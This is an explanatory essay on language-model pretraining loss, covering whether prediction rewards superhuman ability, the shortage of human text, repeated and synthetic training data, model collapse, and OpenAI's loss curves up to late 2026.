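Branwen had doubts about the argument too, and had not found it convincing before GPT-3. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists, or far larger models than anyone could build. Learning facts and surface patterns also lowers the loss, so a model might use all its capacity on those and never learn to reason.

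### From the text to whatever produced it

In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether next-token prediction could do more than match people. Sutskever replied that predicting a token well "means that you understand the underlying reality that led to" it. People's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so a model that predicts their writing well enough has to capture those too. Sutskever thought such a model could even work out, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree", what an imaginary person of far greater ability would do. This claim is about what a model can write, and it could be false even if prediction does require superhuman ability.

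In 2019 Sutskever gave the example of a murder mystery, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Near the end, the text reveals the murderer's name. To predict the name, a model has to work out from the clues who did it. The author may never have done that, because an author can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues.

In this example, solving the case lowers the loss very little. If six suspects are equally likely, a model that can't tell them apart has a loss of log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits on the culprit's name. Eliminating that loss in a novel of 100,000 tokens lowers the average by only 0.000026 bits per token. A model can also get part of that reduction without any detective work, by learning that the first person the police arrest is rarely guilty.

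Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, asked whether the difficulty of predicting all the text on the internet stops at the level of the most intelligent person who wrote any of it. He argued that it doesn't, and gave examples that make quite different demands on a predictor:

- **Computation.** A web page may list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Another may list hashes, which are scrambled versions of a text that are easy to compute and very hard to reverse, each followed by the original text.
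- **Facts about the world.** The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and a news story reports what happened that day.
- **Knowledge of the writer.** People make mistakes, and a predictor has to anticipate which ones. If someone makes up random words and the fourth is "mongo", a good enough predictor that had read everything they ever posted might have given "mongo" a probability of 20 percent.
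- **Speed.** People spend hours or days on some texts, while a model has a fixed number of computing steps for each token.

The examples about facts and writers are weaker than they look, because some of the difficulty is entropy. No amount of intelligence could predict the winning lottery numbers in tomorrow's paper, and the same may be true of "mongo" if nothing in the person's past writing points to it. One critic replied that a mind able to predict such words would need so much data and computing power that it belongs in a philosophical thought experiment. The critic also divided human errors into systematic and random ones. A pupil who always forgets to carry will write 75 as the sum of 47 and 38, and the easiest way to predict that is to add in the same faulty way, which takes no more ability than the pupil has. Random errors are noise to any realistic predictor.

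The computational examples don't have this problem. Once the product appears in the text, a predictor has all the information it needs to find the factors and only has to compute them.

### Producing a sample and computing its probability

Yudkowsky also claimed that predicting a particular text usually takes more intelligence than producing a realistic one. He contrasted language models with generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce samples that another network can't tell from real ones. Such a network could produce a realistic list of products and their prime factors by picking two primes for each entry and multiplying them. A language model that is given the product first has to assign a high probability to the factors someone else picked.

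In computer science, *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) had already made this distinction precise by defining two kinds of program for a source of random outputs. A generator takes random bits and produces each output as often as the source does. An evaluator takes an output and computes the probability that the source would produce it.

Calculating the probability of an output can take far more computation than producing it. Suppose every town on a map flips a coin to decide whether to post a guard. Each road is marked 1 if at least one of the two towns it connects has a guard, and 0 otherwise. Producing a set of marks takes one coin flip per town. Finding the probability that every road is marked 1 means counting the combinations of coin flips that give that result. With three towns in a row and two roads between them, 5 of the 8 combinations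 do, so the probability is 5/8. With 1,000 towns there are about 10³⁰¹ combinations, and no known method can quickly count the ones that do on every map.

Kearns and colleagues studied sources of this kind, in which each output bit is 1 if any of a few coins came up heads. They proved that computing the probability of a given output is #P-hard when each bit depends on up to three coins, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. They also found an algorithm that reconstructs such a source exactly from samples of its output, and runs reasonably fast if each bit depends on only a few coins. A learner could therefore imitate the source perfectly and still be unable to compute how probable a given output is.

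Next-token loss measures how well a model evaluates the probability of a given text. Multiplying the token probabilities from a perfect next-token predictor for this source would give the probability of any output, and so solve the counting problem.

However, the theorem concerns the hardest outputs, which may almost never occur, so it does not show that a predictor would have a high average loss. For a source with 20 basic coins, the hard outputs in the proof each have a probability of at most 1 in 2¹⁹⁰. Evaluating is also not always harder than generating. Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* describes sources for which a program can learn to compute probabilities efficiently but cannot feasibly learn to produce samples. Similarly, checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one.

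A language model that can predict text can always produce it too. The model gives probabilities for one token at a time, so it can write by picking a token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. A model of this type can therefore imitate a source perfectly if it can predict that source perfectly, but the reverse isn't true.

### The product before its factors

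To make Yudkowsky's list of primes concrete, suppose a writer picks two random 512-bit primes (about 154 digits each), multiplies them, and prints the product followed by the two factors. A laptop does this in well under a second. Recovering the factors from the product is far harder. When Yudkowsky wrote, the largest such product anyone had publicly factored had 829 bits, and this one has about 1,024.

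There are about 2^502.5 primes of 512 bits, so picking one at random creates 502.5 bits of entropy, and picking two creates 1,005. The table gives the total loss on one printed line, in bits:

| Order on the page | Predictor that can factor | Predictor that can multiply and divide but not factor |
|---|---|---|
| Factors, then product | 1,005 | 1,005 |
| Product, then factors | 1,005 | about 1,520 |

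The writer does the same work whether it prints the factors or the product first. When the factors come first, both predictors lose 502.5 bits on each and then calculate the product. When the product comes first, the predictor that can factor loses 1,004 bits on the product and one more on which factor the writer prints first. The other predictor can hardly distinguish the product from any other large number without small factors, so it loses about 1,020 bits on the product. It then loses about 500 on the first factor and finds the second by division.

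Knowing more mathematics helps even a predictor that can't factor. In 1996 the cryptographer Don Coppersmith published a fast method for finding the rest of a factor once about half of its leading digits are known. A predictor that could run this method would lose about 250 bits on the first factor instead of 500.

The example proves that the loss on text that people can easily produce may reward abilities that no person has. It also shows how weak the reward can be. If such a line occurs once in a billion tokens, learning to factor lowers the average loss by

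500 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.0000005 bits per token

Such lines would have to appear once every 50,000 tokens to change the loss by even 0.01 bits. A developer could not tell from the average loss alone whether a model had learned to factor.

### Entropy for a predictor with limited computing power

The extra 500 bits are divergence under the definition of entropy used so far, because a predictor with unlimited computing power would avoid them. For a predictor that can't factor, they behave exactly like entropy, because no amount of further text about the same numbers reduces them.

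Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a version of entropy that takes this into account. Let V be the set of predictors that someone is able to use. Then

entropy relative to V = the lowest average loss of any predictor in V

If V contains every possible predictor, this is Shannon's entropy. Removing predictors from V can only raise it or leave it the same. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted coded messages. In Shannon's theory, the messages contain the enemy's plans whether or not anyone can decode them, so decoding adds no information. But a reader who can't break the code finds almost nothing usable in the messages until someone decodes them, so for that reader decoding creates usable information.

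The loss of a real model then has three parts:

loss = entropy + cost of limited computation + cost of imperfect training

Limited computation adds to the loss an amount equal to the entropy relative to V minus Shannon's entropy. Imperfect training adds the difference between the model's loss and that of the best predictor in V. Better training alone can reduce only the second amount. Reducing the first takes a larger V, for example through bigger models or more computing steps per token.

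Finzi and colleagues define V by running time and also count the length of the program. For a time limit T, they look for the program that makes this total as small as possible:

length of the program + average number of bits needed to encode the data with it

The length of the best program is the data's "epiplexity", which measures how much structure an observer with that much time can learn. The number of extra bits needed to encode the data using that program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part that looks random to this observer.

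A string's time-bounded entropy can be far larger than its Shannon entropy. Pseudorandom number generators, for example, stretch a short random seed into a long string of bits that no fast program can tell from coin flips. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, the string's Shannon entropy is 256 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million. Finzi and colleagues prove this for generators in general, on the usual cryptographic assumption that such generators exist. The string's epiplexity is close to zero, because a fast program can learn almost nothing about it.

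The lowest loss achievable in practice therefore depends on compute. Finzi and colleagues expect the time-bounded entropy of a dataset to fall as compute grows, and its epiplexity to rise, because an observer with more compute finds structure in what used to look like noise. This is another reason to distrust the constants in scaling laws. If none of the models in a fit can do a certain kind of calculation, the fit can count the resulting loss as irreducible, and a later model that can do the calculation will get below the supposed minimum. The difference would be far too small to see for lists of primes, but its size for human text as a whole is unknown, since it depends on how often writers state conclusions that follow from earlier text but take a lot of work to reach.

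### Do networks learn what the source never did?

The argument so far is about what a perfect predictor would need. Finzi and colleagues also trained networks on artificial data to see whether they learn abilities that the program that generated the data doesn't use.

In one experiment, the program draws a random row of 32 cells, each on or off. It then updates the row four times by a fixed rule called rule 30, under which a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The network is given the starting row with h cells removed and has to predict the final row. The best possible loss is h bits, and reaching it requires deducing the missing cells from the first part of the final row. The program never has to do this, because it has the full starting row. The networks reached this loss, but the compute they needed grew exponentially with h, which suggests that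 they were in effect trying all 2ʰ possibilities.

Another experiment used sequences of 512 symbols. A program used a random table that gave the probability of each of eight symbols following each of the others. It printed part of the table, then a sequence generated from the whole table. To predict well, a network had to use the printed probabilities where they applied and estimate the rest from the sequence. The networks' final loss matched the theoretical loss for doing both, although the program only had to look up probabilities in the table.

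The order of the data mattered for real games too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. Inferring the moves from the final position takes more knowledge of chess than working out the position from the moves, which only requires tracking the pieces. The models that saw the position first had a higher loss, but their estimated epiplexity indicated that they had learned more. After further training on new tasks, they matched the other models on chess puzzles and were considerably more accurate at judging which side was ahead.

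These results contradict the simple view that a model trained to match a source can learn only what the source does. In the chess result, the models with the higher loss had learned more, so a lower loss doesn't always mean that a model has learned more. But in the experiments with missing information, almost every training example required the extra ability, which is far from true of human text. Doubling the compute for each hidden cell also becomes impossible long before 500 hidden bits.

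A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made a similar point with a version of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's next move in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program can train on the game, learn nothing about breaking codes, and still win a third of the time, so the difficulty of perfect play doesn't show how capable the program is.

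Factoring is especially hard to learn through training. Training changes the parameters in small steps, and each step has to lower the loss a little, but half of a factoring method doesn't lower it at all. A model might be able to start with small primes, but methods that work for them become useless long before 512 bits.

For many hard predictions in human text, partial knowledge does lower the loss. Suppose a physics paper of 10,000 tokens contains ten results that had to be measured but that a good enough physicist could have foreseen. A model that knows no physics gives each correct result a probability of 1/8. One that knows a little gives it 1/4 and saves one bit per result, and one that knows a lot gives it 1/2 and saves two. Over the whole paper, good physics saves 20 bits, or 0.002 bits per token. If one percent of all text is like this, the average saving is 0.00002 bits per token.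 That is tiny, but it is 40 times the saving from factoring, and a model can achieve it gradually. Examples like this one therefore make the best case for superhuman prediction, even though factoring gives a cleaner proof.

### Simulators and brains

Yudkowsky ended his essay by rejecting two other descriptions of language models, as imitators and as simulators. The simulator view, which had become popular among AI safety researchers in 2022, separates the trained network from the characters in the text it produces, much as the laws of physics are separate from the objects that obey them. The same network can continue an expert's lecture or a confused student's essay, so a badly reasoned essay may be an accurate prediction rather than a sign that the network can't reason. People who hold this view also think that what a model can learn is limited by what all the texts together reveal about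 the world, not by the ability of the best author.

The simulator view agrees with Yudkowsky on that point. He objects to the idea that being able to play any character is the hard part and working out which one to play is then easy. In the "mongo" example, nearly all the difficulty is in working out exactly who is talking and what they are thinking.

Commenters replied that the essay shows only that the training task is prediction, and that the network may well perform this task by imitating human reasoning internally. One proposed asking a model directly how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict what a person would write while thinking the question through step by step. If the second prompt gave better answers, much of the model's useful ability would come from copying the way people reason. Sutskever's remarks to Patel suggest that the second prompt would have done better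 in 2023. He said that models were bad at reasoning in several steps when they had to do it silently, and quite good when they could "think out loud". That is consistent with a model whose best reasoning follows human steps, but writing out steps also gives a model more computation, whether or not the steps are human.

The essay's most contested claim is that the task of language models is "harder than being an actual human". Critics answered that much of what a brain does is also prediction, in its case of sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting text perfectly. For example, a physicist looking at particle collider data is trying to predict the result of billions of collisions. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a more recent version of this reply, that people are predictors of sense data at the same level at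 which an AI is a predictor of tokens. On this view, the essay compares perfect performance at predicting text with ordinary performance at being human.

In the comments, Yudkowsky accepted a more modest reading, that predicting text perfectly is harder than predicting it as well as a person does. Another commenter had pointed out that the same is true of almost any task, including playing chess and calculating the digits of π.

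The objections don't refute the modest version of the argument, which is that text written by people does not limit a predictor to human ability. The loss keeps rewarding better prediction after a model has surpassed every author. This refutes the common argument that a model trained on human text must stop at the human level. It doesn't show that a model has to become superhuman to reach any particular loss above the entropy, and the tokens that take superhuman ability to predict may contribute so little to the average loss that the model never learns to predict them well. Human brains spend a lifetime predicting their surroundings, where there is also always more to get right, and they still end up with human ability.

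## 2022 to 2025: running short of human text

Under the Chinchilla law, a developer with more compute also needs more text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, while web text grows 3 percent a year. At those rates developers will eventually run short of text, but it is less clear when, or how much the shortage will raise the loss.

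### How much text there is

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human text, and they revised the estimate in 2024. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token covers about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they got 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Based on filtering experiments, they then assumed that only 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough to train on once duplicates are gone. They also multiplied by three to five, because training on the same text several times can still help a model. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens.

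The largest training sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had historically grown 2.4-fold a year. They forecast that if this growth continued, a single training set would equal the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028. In the 2022 version, they had expected high-quality text to run out by 2026. Fortune (2024) attributes the later date partly to new techniques for getting more out of the same text. Carefully filtered web pages had also turned out to train better models than hand-picked collections, which enlarged the pool of usable text.

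If training sets kept growing at that rate, the largest would have roughly 100 to 150 trillion tokens at the end of 2026, a third to a half of the stock. That fits the median forecast of 2028. People outside the companies would need the sizes of current training sets to check this, and OpenAI and Google did not publish those sizes even for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

Other sources of human text would not delay the shortage much. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of that text would delay the shortage by about a year and a half and gravely violate users' privacy. Paying ten million people to write all day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

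Using up the stock of human text would not by itself leave the loss very high. If the Chinchilla law held that far, limited data would add only about 0.04 nats to the loss of a model trained on 300 trillion tokens, or 0.01 under the 2024 refit. Both figures are long extrapolations and average over all text, but some kinds of text are already scarce. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematics, medical data and languages other than English.

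Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports a talk that Ilya Sutskever gave in December 2024, after leaving OpenAI. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," Sutskever said, because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet. He compared data to fossil fuel and suggested that AI agents and synthetic data would come next. His remark is about lowering the loss by training on more and more new text. Developers can also reuse the text they have or have models write more.

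### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how well repeated text substitutes for new text in training. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, and repeated the training text up to 1,500 times. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model of the same size trained on 178 billion different tokens.

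They assumed that a token loses a fixed fraction of its remaining value each time the model sees it again. That gives a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repetitions, one less than the number of passes. R* is a fitted constant of about 15. For four passes, R is 3 and the formula gives 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−0.2)) = 3.7 times the unique text.

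| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of the unique text | Added by the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 16 | 0 |

By this formula repetition can never hurt, but in practice a model that sees the same passages too often overfits, and its loss on held-out text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in their own runs, and expected that better regularization would prevent it. (Regularization is any change to training that discourages overfitting.)

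Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each run on repeated text with a run on the same text for one pass and a run of equal length on only fresh text. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent as much as fresh text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four to ten passes, depending on the number of training tokens per parameter. With R* at 15, the 2023 formula gives about 25 passes. The two studies used different training methods, and Chai and Xiong used none of the usual regularization, so overfitting was worse.

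They also found that larger models overfit sooner when the text is fixed. On a billion unique tokens, a model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 passes, and one with 2 billion reached it after about 4. Repeating each portion several times in a row, instead of going through all the text before starting again, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Code tolerated less repetition than prose.

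*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) lets R* vary with model size and with the amount of text per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, its fit gives an R* of about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters and about 2 for one with 3 billion. If that trend continues, repetition would help the largest models little. But the fit also implies that repeats lose value when a model has more text per parameter, and Chai and Xiong measured the opposite. They attribute the disagreement to the method of inferring the value of repeats from a fitted law, which turns small errors in the loss into large errors in effective data. Neither team trained a model above 2 billion parameters, so the value of a fourth pass for a model a hundred times larger is still a guess.

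### Fixed text and unlimited compute

Kim and colleagues studied how low the loss can go with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, the lowest loss they could reach was 3.75. Too many passes over the text raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

They first strengthened weight decay, a form of regularization that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if the data keep pushing it there. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With weight decay tuned for each size, larger models were always better, and the loss followed

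loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. An infinitely large model would therefore reach 3.43.

They then trained several models on the same text, with different random starting points and data orders, and averaged their predictions. Each model in such a group, called an ensemble, learns somewhat different patterns. Large ensembles worked best when their members had overfitted a little. An ensemble of just three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the 3.43 estimated for a single infinitely large model.

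| Method on 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Text the standard method would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 × |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 × |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | not reported |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17 × |

All rows but the first are extrapolations, and the last is based on other extrapolations. But much of the gain appeared in models that Kim and colleagues trained. Together, five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched what the standard method would achieve with 3.75 times the text. The final model need not be large either, since a single 300-million-parameter model, trained on the original text plus text generated by an ensemble of eight, kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage.

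These results weaken the claim that a given amount of text sets a hard limit on loss. The same 200 million tokens gave a loss of 3.75 with one method and an estimated 3.17 with another, so the limit in the Chinchilla law depends partly on the training method. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The curves fitted to all three methods they compared approached nearly the same loss with unlimited text, between 1.89 and 1.96. Better methods thus seem to reduce the text needed to reach a given loss without changing this floor. With 200 million tokens, the best method removes about a third of the loss above a floor of 1.9.

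A fivefold gain in data efficiency would postpone the shortage by just under two years if training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year. The gain may also not hold at full scale, since Llama 3 trained on more than 9,000 times as much text as the largest of these experiments. Repeating the five-model ensemble on Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, with the same ratio of parameters to text, would take five models of about 100 trillion parameters each. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) adds that the best settings can require an impractical number of training steps, which have to run one after another however many chips a developer has.

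*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes slowrun, a benchmark in which competitors train models on the same 100 million tokens with essentially unlimited compute.

### Predicting words in any order

A diffusion language model is trained to predict randomly hidden tokens in a passage, using the text both before and after them. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model has new predictions to make even when it sees the same passage again.

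In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary ones on up to 100 million unique tokens. The best ordinary model stopped improving after 50 passes, at a loss of 3.71. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and showed no sign of overfitting. When they fitted the 2023 formula, R* was about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for ordinary ones. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that diffusion models overtook ordinary ones with enough passes, this time on 10 billion tokens of Python code.

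Much of this advantage came from weak regularization of the ordinary models. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the comparison on 100 million tokens and then applied the strong weight decay that Kim and colleagues had recommended:

| Model with 257 million parameters | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
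| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The reported loss of a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss, so the last column is close to a tie. Xu and colleagues then trained ordinary models on both the original passages and copies with hidden tokens, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried hiding tokens in ordinary training without success, but they used the usual weight decay. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also attributes most of the benefit of diffusion to randomly hiding tokens, which can be done when training ordinary models too.

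Diffusion also needs a lot of compute before it overtakes ordinary training. According to a fit by Prabhudesai and colleagues, with ten times as much text, diffusion needs about 150 times as much compute to overtake it.

### Text written by models

Text that a model writes contains no facts about the world beyond those in its training data and its prompt, except by luck. For example, if a museum's catalogue leaves out when the museum bought a painting, a model given only the catalogue can rewrite it a thousand times without adding the date. Model-written text can still help another model learn, for several reasons.

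One reason model-written text can help train a later model is that working something out takes computation. From "the bridge opened in 1890 and stood for 60 years", a model can write "the bridge came down in 1950", and a later model can learn the date without doing the arithmetic. Finzi and colleagues distinguish in this way between what a text implies and what a reader with limited compute can get out of it. The writing model may also pass on information from text that the learner hasn't read. In mathematics, programming and games, a program can check the answers and keep only the correct ones, and each check adds information that the model did not have. Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry, which learned geometry entirely from synthetic data, but they find it less clear that this works for ordinary prose, where no program can separate good answers from bad ones.

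Even a model's own unchecked text can be useful training data. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on that text and the original data. The new model had a clearly lower loss than the first. They suggest this works like an ensemble of the two models, since the new model learns some patterns of its own and copies others from the first.

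Rewriting existing pages is the most common method. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work by Maini and colleagues, in which rephrased web pages made pretraining about three times faster, and by Kang and colleagues, in which a mixture with 30 percent rephrased text made it five to ten times faster. Faster training does not necessarily mean a lower final loss. Qin and colleagues themselves had a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrite each document up to 16 times, in formats such as questions and tables. At 20 tokens per parameter, rewriting clearly beat plain repetition for models with up to 50 million parameters but did clearly worse above 190 million. Their fit implies that rewriting has no benefit above 7 billion. The cause may be the small rewriting model rather than the method, because a much larger model can learn little from the output of one with 1.7 billion parameters.

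### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied language models that each learned from text written by the one before. They trained a small language model further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, and trained the next model on those continuations. They repeated this for several generations. Later models produced more and more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some errors that the first model would never have made. The researchers call this degeneration "model collapse".

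When each model trains on the previous model's output, rare material disappears first. Suppose a phrase makes up one in a million of the phrases in human text, and a perfect model of that text writes a million phrases. The rare phrase has a 37 percent chance of being missing from that output. If it is missing, the next model trains without it and is unlikely to write it. Repeated often enough, this leaves only the most common material. Loss on human text then rises, because every rare token that the model gives a near-zero probability adds a lot to the loss.

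The damage in the experiment was limited. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the perplexity levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's, a loss increase of 0.12 to 0.41 nats. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original data in each generation, the degradation was minor.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away their old data. They trained series of small models on simple stories, with each model generating training text for the next. The loss rose with every generation when the new text replaced the previous text, but stayed level or fell when they added it to everything before it. They also proved a version of this for linear models. If each generation's text replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total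 grows without limit. If the text accumulates, generation i adds error proportional to 1/i², because its text is a shrinking share of the whole. The total then stays bounded, since the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that models trained on accumulated data end up worse than a model trained on the real data alone, even though their error stays bounded. Some of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in loss to an increase without limit. They consider the catastrophic versions avoidable but take the disappearance of rare material seriously.

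On the actual web, AI-written text is better described as adding to human text than replacing it, since developers can keep copies of pages from before ChatGPT. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. They estimate that people upload 180 to 500 trillion tokens a year. Most of the models' output probably stayed in private conversations. The part that reaches the web makes new human text harder to find, and it is most likely to lack the unusual facts and phrasings that a large model has yet to learn.

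AI-written pages can also distort the measurement of loss. Models tend to predict one another's text more accurately than human text, so a test set with more AI-written text gives a lower loss even if the model is no better at predicting human text. Ivanov's remedy for memorised test text is to use only pages newer than the model, which makes this problem worse because the newest pages are the most likely to be AI-written.

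## 2023 to 2026: the loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

By the end of 2024, many people in the industry believed that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile improvements, well before developers ran out of text. That November, several news outlets reported that the newest large models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had fallen short of their developers' hopes. OpenAI's model, code-named Orion, reportedly improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

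These reports seldom distinguished between two possibilities. Larger training runs might no longer have lowered the loss as much as the scaling laws predicted, or the loss might have fallen as predicted while the finished models gained fewer useful abilities than the developers had expected. Only the first would be a plateau in loss, and outsiders could not check for it because, as Kaplan points out, companies rarely share this kind of data.

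OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model at that point and was expensive to run. Two months later OpenAI released o3, which had a weaker base model but much more RL training, and did better on benchmarks overall.

People who thought scaling had failed made GPT-4.5 their main example. Others answered that the companies had not properly tried it. They argued that in 2024 and 2025, money spent on RL improved models far more than the same money spent on a larger base model, so developers put off the biggest pretraining runs. The chips of the time also had too little memory to run very large models cheaply, which made it hard to give GPT-4.5 as much RL as smaller models got. Raschka maintained throughout 2025 that pretraining was still improving but had become "boring" next to RL. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) blames OpenAI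 rather than the method and calls it common knowledge that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years.

According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for training AI models, the GPT-4.5 team thought of pretraining as compression and judged the model more by its loss than by benchmarks. The team measured the loss on OpenAI's internal code, which it had kept out of training. In November 2026, OpenAI published losses of this kind for its models since GPT-3.5.

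### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the figures on November 22 with a proposal that developers agree not to go below certain losses until they can understand and monitor their models better, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider helpful but weaker than other ways of slowing AI development. The table gives seven points from the series, with the perplexity that follows from each loss:

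| Model | Released | Loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Internal model | unreleased, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

GPT-4.5's loss was lower than that of any earlier OpenAI model, but only 3 percent lower than GPT-4o's. Under the 2020 law for compute, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by 11 percent, which would have taken GPT-4o's loss from 0.904 to about 0.81. This comparison is loose because the 2020 law describes web text, OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, and part of the loss on code is entropy that no model can remove. The figures rule out the strongest version of the plateau claim, that a bigger run no longer lowers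 the loss at all, but they don't show whether GPT-4.5 did as well as a scaling law would have predicted.

Mowshowitz notes that loss stayed flat for almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but this is weaker evidence of a plateau than it looks. GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, and o3's is only 0.002 lower, probably because OpenAI built all three on the same base model or on close variants of it. If so, loss stayed flat because OpenAI was releasing new products without a new large pretraining run, and we can infer little about what such a run would have achieved. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

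The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5's loss, and GPT-6.2 Astra's was far lower than both. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.143 nats below GPT-4o's, about five times the drop from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

### How sharply the curve bends

Two days after OpenAI published the series, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They plotted the losses against release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by 0.022 a year before that point and by 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives METR's range for this ratio as about 4 to 10.

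Two joined lines have four adjustable numbers (a starting height, two slopes and the date of the break), and the series has only about a dozen points. The steep line covers nine months. The shallow one averages over a very uneven period, because most of the fall before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A line from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 falls by about 0.018 a year, while a line from GPT-4 to o3, released two months after GPT-4.5, falls by only about 0.004. The acceleration is clear whichever of these lines is used, but the figure of seven depends on which models the lines pass through.

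METR left the unreleased model out of the fit. That was cautious, because the chart dates this model by when OpenAI evaluated it and the others by when OpenAI released them. Companies usually finish a model some time before releasing it, so including this one would have made the recent fall in loss look faster. Its loss is about 0.03 nats below GPT-6.2 Astra's, or roughly two months of progress at the steep rate. A shorter wait between training and release would also steepen the curve, even if the pace of research stayed the same.

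gw objects to the plot itself, calling it clickbait that many people will see without reading the analysis beneath it. In gw's view, the break coincides with a base model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the steep stretch is a company catching up after a delay, the average over both stretches is a better guide to the underlying pace. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, twice the slow rate and a quarter of the fast one. gw offers this as the explanation that others have to beat, without claiming that it is certainly right.

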